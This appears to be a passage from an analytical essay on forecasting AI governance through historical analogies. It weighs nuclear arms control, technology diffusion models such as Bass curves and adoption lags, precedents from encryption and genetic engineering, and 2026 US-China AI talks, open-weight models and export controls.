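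A large AI data centre is easier to find than a bomb in a warehouse, but a satellite cannot show what the chips inside are computing. An inspector would need access to the chips or to records that the owner could not falsify. In a 2023 study that Hatz cites, Baker argued that negotiators could reduce these difficulties to levels that nuclear inspectors have handled, if governments concentrate on chips and develop inspection methods in advance. Inspectors would still face Oppenheimer's problem, because the same data centre can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon.

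### Six differences and what they do to a forecast

One example is the question of whether the United States and China will, by the end of 2028, sign a treaty that limits their AI systems and lets each country check the other's compliance. The table compares AI with nuclear weapons at the time of the test ban.

| Difference | Nuclear weapons in 1963 | AI in late 2026 | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
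| Number of actors | Four states had tested a bomb. | Two states lead, each with several competing developers. | Slightly lower, because others could catch up while the two hold back |
| Private ownership | Governments owned the weapons. | Companies own most of the leading models. | Lower, because governments must first bind their companies |
| Visible materials | Bombs need uranium or plutonium from large plants. | Models need chips and data centres, but the software is invisible. | Lower for limits on software, less so for limits on large data centres |
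| Civilian use | A treaty could restrict warheads and spare power stations. | The same model can serve offices, hospitals and armies. | Lower, because limits would cost the economy more |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own nuclear material. | Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy it. | Lower, because one leak could undo the limits |
| Agreement on the danger | Hiroshima and radioactive fallout had shown it. | Both governments speak of risks but differ over curbs. | Lower, though recent incidents have narrowed the gap |

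All six differences lower the forecast, but a forecaster who adjusts separately for each will lower it too much, because some of them overlap. Invisible software and easy copying, for example, both matter mainly because they make cheating hard to detect. Suppose the forecast starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Halving the odds once for each difference gives 1 to 576, which is below 0.2%. If the six differences amount to only three separate obstacles, the odds are 1 to 72, or about 1.4%, which is about eight times as high.

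Private ownership may be less of an obstacle than it looks. According to Mahmood, the heads of leading laboratories including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called in September 2026 for slower frontier development. He describes them as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slowdown if the others did but none will slow down alone. A treaty could solve that problem. But the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, provides for internal controls, an oversight team and outside audits without legally compelling any company to act. That makes it a weak basis for promises to another government.

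Civilian use of AI makes a treaty less likely, but it also gives legislators experience of ordinary harms and a reason to regulate products at home. A forecaster who lowers the chance of a treaty because of civilian use should not also lower the chance of a domestic safety law.

### US-China talks by December 2026

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks on AI itself advanced mainly through trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI during economic consultations in the United States. That explains why Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), two days later, called the November 2026 session the "next round".

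Besides plans for a dialogue and an incident channel, the September summit in Washington produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the US and Chinese armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments' statements set no limits on either country's models, chips or data centres. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had since said the dialogue would take place in Shenzhen and that the two sides would share AI testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

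Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His account fits the Chinese statement from September that AI must remain under human control. But on 28 November Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

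The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own chip industry. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought progress would be easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

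### Confidence-building and the question of parity

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published in November 2026, Lonergan argues that the September agreements are not arms control, because they restrain neither country and include no verification or enforcement. She compares them instead with the confidence-building measures of the cold war, voluntary steps by which Washington and Moscow made their actions more transparent and reduced the risk of accidental war. These measures give forecasters a better reference class than the nuclear treaties do. Rivals can agree to talk while both keep building, so the tighter chip controls need not make a working channel much less likely.

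In considering what a real limit would require, Mahmood argues that past agreements on strategic arms were made either between equals or after one country had decided that it could not win and accepted a worse position. Some American policymakers want to extend their country's lead to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping that China will settle early to avoid a more lopsided deal later.

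The test ban complicates Mahmood's rule. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1963, when the United States had more than six times as many nuclear warheads. Mahmood could answer that the treaty did not take away the American advantage, which is true, and that his rule covers only agreements on strategic arms. But his exception for a country that decides it cannot win makes the rule hard to test, because the weaker side's signature on almost any unequal agreement can be taken as evidence that it had given up.

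The Baruch Plan is a warning to those who want to wait for a longer lead. The Soviet Union faced a rival with a nuclear monopoly, chose to build its own bomb, and had it less than three years after the vote on the plan. China may make the same choice, although Bessent thinks its chip industry is many years behind. The Soviet precedent applies less the longer China would need to catch up.

Parity in technology may also matter less than shared vulnerability. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. If each side could wreck the other's data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues envisage, both might want limits even while one was ahead in AI. Mahmood reports that Ukrainian drones have damaged three data centres of the Russian company Yandex, so such buildings are vulnerable. But Ukraine attacked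 during a war, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown that it would risk such an attack in peacetime.

### How well the precedents would have done

Each precedent leads to a forecast that someone could have made early in 2026 and that the record now allows a reader to check.

| Precedent | Forecast for 2026 | Record by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson's arms race | Both sides keep building, whatever they say to each other. | Washington tightened its chip controls, and China worked on its own chips. |
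| The Baruch Plan | Beijing rejects a control plan that preserves an American lead. | The summit statements contain no such plan. |
| The 1963 hotline | A channel follows a frightening crisis and works within weeks of the agreement. | The governments agreed on a channel without a crisis between them, but on 17 November its staffing was still not public. |
| The 1963 test ban | The rivals agree only on what each can check from outside. | They agreed on human control of military AI, which neither can check from outside. |
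| Treaties between equals | The rivals accept no limits on capability while one is ahead. | They agreed on none. |

The analogy's successful forecasts were easy to make. A forecaster who knew no nuclear history could have predicted that both countries would keep building AI and would not sign a treaty limiting it within a year, because governments seldom make such large changes so quickly. Someone who gave the treaty a 5% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0025, whether they based the 5% on the Baruch Plan or on the general rule that most treaties take years.

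The closest precedents would have misled forecasters on the harder questions. In Shenzhen the leaders chose an understanding that nobody can verify, although the test ban suggests that governments leave out whatever they cannot verify. The leaders could do so because the promise required them to give up little. Neither government had announced a plan to let AI launch a major attack by itself, whereas a ban on underground tests would have stopped work that both sides wanted to continue. A forecaster who asked what governments would have to give up for each promise, as well as whether anyone could check it, would have had a better chance of predicting the Shenzhen understanding.

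The hotline opened 71 days after the 1963 agreement, which specified the cables, the equipment and the terminals. The statements of 26 September 2026 gave only an intention, so the 71-day count should begin when Washington and Beijing publish an equally detailed text. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If such a text is published there, a forecaster would have good reason to raise the chance of a working channel by June 2027.

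## The parallel with the spread of earlier technologies

Many AI rules concern effects that appear only as people and firms adopt the technology. To predict how fast AI will spread, forecasters often compare it with electricity, the telephone or the internet.

### The S-shaped curve

The share of people who use a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few people start early, growth speeds up as others copy them, and it slows once most of the likely users have joined. The economist Zvi Griliches described this shape in 1957 in the spread of hybrid corn across American farms. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo recount his work in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization.

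Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, offered a simple explanation. Let *M* be the number of people who will ever adopt a product (the ceiling), and *Nₜ₋₁* the number who had adopted it by the end of last year. The number of new adopters this year is

*nₜ* = (*p* + *q* × *Nₜ₋₁* ÷ *M*) × (*M* − *Nₜ₋₁*).

The last bracket is the number of people who have not yet adopted, and the first is the share of them who adopt this year. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the share who would adopt regardless of what others do. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how much the share adopting each year rises as more people adopt. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives the example of a room temperature control with *p* at 0.1, *q* at 0.41 and a market of 16 million units. The model predicts sales of 1.6 million in the first year and (0.1 + 0.41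 × 0.1) × 14.4 million, or about 2 million, in the second.

Bass tested the model on eleven household products and found that it predicted the size and timing of peak sales well. But he used historical data, and a forecaster has only the early part of the curve. In an invented example, early sales would be nearly the same for a technology with a small market (*M* = 100 million, *p* = 0.01, *q* = 0.53) as for one with a large market (*M* = 400 million, *p* = 0.0025, *q* = 0.50).

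| End of year | Users in the small market (millions) | Users in the large market (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 19.9 | 20.2 |
| 8 | 40.8 | 45.9 |
| 10 | 67.9 | 95.9 |
| 14 | 97.1 | 277.6 |

For the first six years, the two counts differ by at most 2%, which ordinary counting errors could hide. But growth peaks in year 10 in the small market and in year 13 in the large one, which eventually has four times as many users. Early growth depends mainly on *q* and *p* × *M*, and *p* × *M* is 1 million in both cases. The ceiling has little effect until a substantial share of the market has adopted.

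More early data may not help. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some families of S-curves, even unlimited, error-free early data cannot reveal the ceiling. Forecasters who fit such curves also tend to place the turning point too close to the present. A paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect a total of about 14 million people, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases. *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (Van Den Bulte and Lilien) reports a similar bias in the Bass model. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling can be 20% too low and *q* 30% too high. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025) finds that a few points spread along the whole curve are more useful than many points at one end, but forecasters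 in the middle of AI's spread have no data from its later stages.

A firm with no sales yet can borrow the Bass model's coefficients of innovation and imitation, *p* and *q*, from a similar product, which is a numerical form of historical analogy. Lilien and colleagues warn that most past data come from products that succeeded, so the borrowed figures make any new product look promising. Comparisons between AI and electricity have the same flaw, because people rarely compare AI with technologies that failed to spread, such as supersonic passenger flight.

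### Adoption lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The 2008 version put the average at 47 years and the median at 35. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. The average delay was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950.

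Comin and Hobijn inferred the lags from how growth in use slowed over time. They set aside about a third of their estimates, mostly because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention, so the average is a rough guide to history. The trend also cannot continue in a straight line. Personal computers, which the data date to 1973, had an average lag of 14 years. If the lag fell by 4.3 years per decade after that, it would reach zero for technologies invented in the mid-2000s.

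Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 119 for ships and 49 for electricity to 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. They fitted a trend in which the lag shrinks by a constant proportion, so it never reaches zero. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Their trend for all technologies gives it a lag of

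e^(4.350 − 0.0111 × (2017 − 1820)) ≈ 8.7 years,

while their trend for technologies invented after 1990 gives about 2 years. The shorter estimate relies on only three generations of mobile network, and Fink and colleagues measured those by how many people lived within range of a signal, whether or not they owned a phone.

The starting date matters as much as the trend. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 prototype, which gives a lag of 37 years. Dating AI from the first neural networks of the 1950s would already give a lag of more than 60 years before ChatGPT.

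A technology can reach a country after a short lag and still be little used there. On average, developing economies used the 31 technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that over two centuries poor countries had closed much of the gap in when technologies arrived, while the gap in how widely people used them had grown. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that the S-curve describes diffusion poorly when researchers measure how intensively people use a technology.

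### The case that AI will follow the pattern

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compared AI to electricity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's transformative effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*). Later that year, they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they do not expect AI research to stall. They think the effects will be gradual even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly, so the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 do not refute their view.

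They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages. Researchers improve what models can do, companies turn models into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can move only so fast. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, hardly anyone was using them, and that changed only when GPT-5 began choosing them automatically. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, though the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

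Factories took a long time to benefit from electricity for similar reasons, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half twenty years later. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same overhead shafts. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, but many waited for a new building before doing so.

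Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies the same idea to rivalry between states. He argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains lasting economic power more by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most industries, throughout its economy than by dominating a few new industries. In his account, the United States pulled ahead in the late nineteenth century, although Germany led in chemistry, because it trained many mechanical engineers who could bring machine tools into ordinary factories. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely. A forecaster who accepts this will pay less attention to which country has the best AI model and more to how many engineers each country has who can put a good one to work in places such as hospitals and warehouses.

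Ding's theory explains these cases well, but three industrial revolutions are a small sample. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is also hard to test soon, because it predicts slow change over "decades". Researchers can already check two of their predictions, though: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Bots had roughly caught up with professional forecasters by mid-2026, which casts doubt on the first prediction. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That result weakens the second prediction but doesn't settle it, because giving to charity need not be against the donor's interests.

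### The case that AI will spread differently

More than a billion people use AI, four years after the release of ChatGPT. Electricity companies had to run a wire to every customer, but AI reached people through phones and internet connections they already had, and it was often free. A company can also copy a finished model at almost no cost, but it needs chips and power to run each copy, so the number of users can grow much faster than the amount of work AI does for them.

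Unlike the electric motor, AI can also do some of the work of adapting organisations to it. Old software is one reason organisations are slow to change, and rewriting it used to take years. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. If such projects become routine, Narayanan and Kapoor's last stage may take much less time than it did for electricity. But an air traffic authority, for example, would still have to test and certify a new system, however quickly AI wrote it.

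AI's growing share of AI research might speed up the earlier stages. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

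Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement cannot remove limits outside the AI system, such as a hospital's procedures or a regulator's rules. This is a good answer if faster research only produces cleverer models, but a weaker one if it also produces models that make fewer mistakes and take less training to use. Mistakes and the need for training are also reasons organisations wait to adopt AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the whole view but invites challenges on two subjects, labour and how much current models help people, the second of which researchers have begun to measure.

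### Access, use and economic effect

The historical parallel may hold for some, but not all, of access, use and economic effects. People have access to a technology when they can get it, and they use it when it becomes part of what they do. Economic effects are changes in what an economy produces or whom it employs.

An experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools shows how much access and use can differ. Oreopoulos and Low reported in *One Click Away* (August 2026) that pupils who had Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor made small gains, similar to those from the lessons alone. The pupils seldom used the tutor, but a count of people with access would have included all of them.

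Programmers use AI far more, so they are a better place to look for economic effects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At the upper figure, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases. Releases per unit of coding activity therefore fell to

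1.3 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.46

of their former level. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to try it.

Bad code does not seem to explain the whole gap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) covers 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This fits the electricity parallel, in which people adopted the new machine before they reorganised the work around it. But a 30% rise in releases is already a large effect, and it came within a few years.

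In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan points out that tests of models do not show whether products are useful. A November 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, supports him. Epoch tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

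Effects on employment are harder to attribute. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). The researchers name AI as a possible cause. The estimate depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued, and employers might have slowed hiring for other reasons.

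By late 2026, access to AI had spread as fast as access to the internet had, or faster, while output was responding more slowly than use. This makes legislating difficult. Vermeer discusses the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they can see what harm it does, changing it has become hard. Access to electricity and its effects both arrived slowly, whereas a billion people may object to losing an AI service before anyone has good measurements of what it does to them.

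### Four precedents for governing a technology

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and asked what had made the governance of each succeed or fail.

Governments controlled nuclear technology chiefly by controlling materials, tests and missiles, which inspectors or instruments could track. They focused on these because secrets leaked and other countries could rediscover what they did not steal. Governments also broadly agreed on the danger. A 1946 law gave a US commission ownership of all fissionable material, but the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only until 1949. President Kennedy later feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up.

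The US government paid for much of the early internet but left its design to engineers, who circulated proposals openly and adopted standards by consensus. In 1995 it handed the main network over to private companies. This arrangement worked because the engineers were used to working openly and few people thought the internet could endanger lives. It also limited what governments could do. For example, the engineers' standards body refused a US request to change its protocols so that officials could lawfully intercept messages.

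Vermeer uses encryption, the coding of messages so that outsiders cannot read them, as a warning. In the 1970s the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop public funding of encryption research. From 1979 it talked to academics instead, and they agreed on a limited security review. But the government kept treating strong encryption as a munition and restricting its export even as banks and online shops came to need it, and the agreement broke down. American firms lost customers abroad, while determined users got strong encryption anyway. After a critical report in 1996, the government removed most of the controls within a few years. The weak versions that companies had built for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

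Genetic engineering provides both a success and a failure. In the early 1970s scientists feared that combining DNA from different organisms might create dangerous microbes. They voluntarily paused some experiments, and in 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on rules for resuming them. The researchers were few, the question was technical and everyone expected the pause to end. By 2018 many more people had a stake in editing human embryos, and they disagreed about its ethics. That year a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, having broken Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it.

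Each precedent therefore applies to AI only under certain conditions.

| Precedent | Conditions for it to apply | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | The danger is grave and widely accepted, entry is expensive, and inspectors can track something physical. | The best models need costly chips and data centres, but governments only partly agree on the danger. |
| Internet | The risks to safety are small. | This fits many office tools but not models that can find and exploit software flaws. |
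| Encryption | Control depends on keeping software from spreading. | This fits models that anyone can download. |
| Genetic engineering | Entry is cheap, the danger is great, and researchers agree on what it is. | Entry is getting cheaper, but researchers still disagree about the danger. |

Vermeer chose these four technologies partly because influential people already wanted to apply their lessons to AI, so the cases can't be used to calculate how often governance succeeds. They are more useful as a list of causes to look for, and different causes may be present in different parts of AI. Vermeer also notes that a moratorium on AI research proposed in 2023 failed, and that even many of its signatories ignored it. A forecaster who had checked for the kind of consensus behind the Asilomar pause would have expected that.

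### Open-weight models and export controls

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best of these models some months behind the leading closed ones. A government that controlled only the closed models could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months, but probably not by the decades that nuclear controls achieved.

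In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as one the company had restricted in April because of that model's hacking ability. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic can do this because Fable 5 runs on computers the company controls, whereas someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

The developer of an open-weight model can still act before release. China's Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored 33%. The Asilomar pause was also voluntary, but the scientists stopped their experiments altogether, while Moonshot gave up less than a fifth of the improvement over the earlier model.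 Kimi's weights became public on 4 November, so regulators cannot recall every copy.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 show which AI exports its government thinks it can still control. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

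China's draft controls should face less pressure for repeal than the American encryption rules did. The American rules restricted the sale of products that companies badly wanted to sell, while the Chinese draft leaves the main ways of selling AI abroad open. A forecaster who relied on encryption alone would expect the controls to cost Chinese firms foreign customers and then collapse, so the precedent is a poor guide to how long they will last. It does correctly suggest that software is hard to contain, and the draft's exemptions mean that the controls will do little to stop the spread of models like Kimi.

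American controls on chips are closer to the nuclear precedent, because officials can count chips and inspect shipments. But chips are harder to control than plutonium, since companies make them in large numbers for ordinary customers. The controls work only while the most dangerous models need many advanced chips. Vermeer warns that controlling physical assets may become impossible if people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

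### Forecasts that the parallel supports

The history of technology is a better guide to the order of events than to their dates. It suggests that countries will become more equal in access to AI sooner than in how much they use it. A researcher could test this in 2028 by asking adults in rich and poor countries whether they have ever used AI and whether they use it every day at work. If this is right, the gap between the countries will be proportionally larger for daily use. The history also suggests that firms will use AI for more of their work well before their output rises to match, because they have to reorganise around it first.

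The encryption precedent supports a forecast that if a government orders a developer to withdraw a popular open-weight model, people will still be able to find copies a year later. Because a file is far easier to hide than a uranium plant, a forecaster could put the probability at 95% or more.

The parallel is not a basis for forecasting the year when AI use will grow fastest or the level at which it will stop growing. The average lag of 45 years covers the arrival of ships and telegraphs in countries around the world, so it does not imply that AI's economic effects will take 45 years. It is also weak evidence of when American firms will get more from software they already have.

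Legislators' decisions are harder to predict from this history because, as a technology spreads, more people might suffer harm and demand a law, but more people would also resist losing the service. None of Vermeer's four precedents shows which group will win in a particular Congress.

For some questions, AI's own record is now long enough to replace the older cases. A forecaster estimating whether an open-weight model will match today's best closed models by December 2027 should start from the gap of some months that Raschka found between open-weight and closed models, and has little reason to consult the history of electricity.
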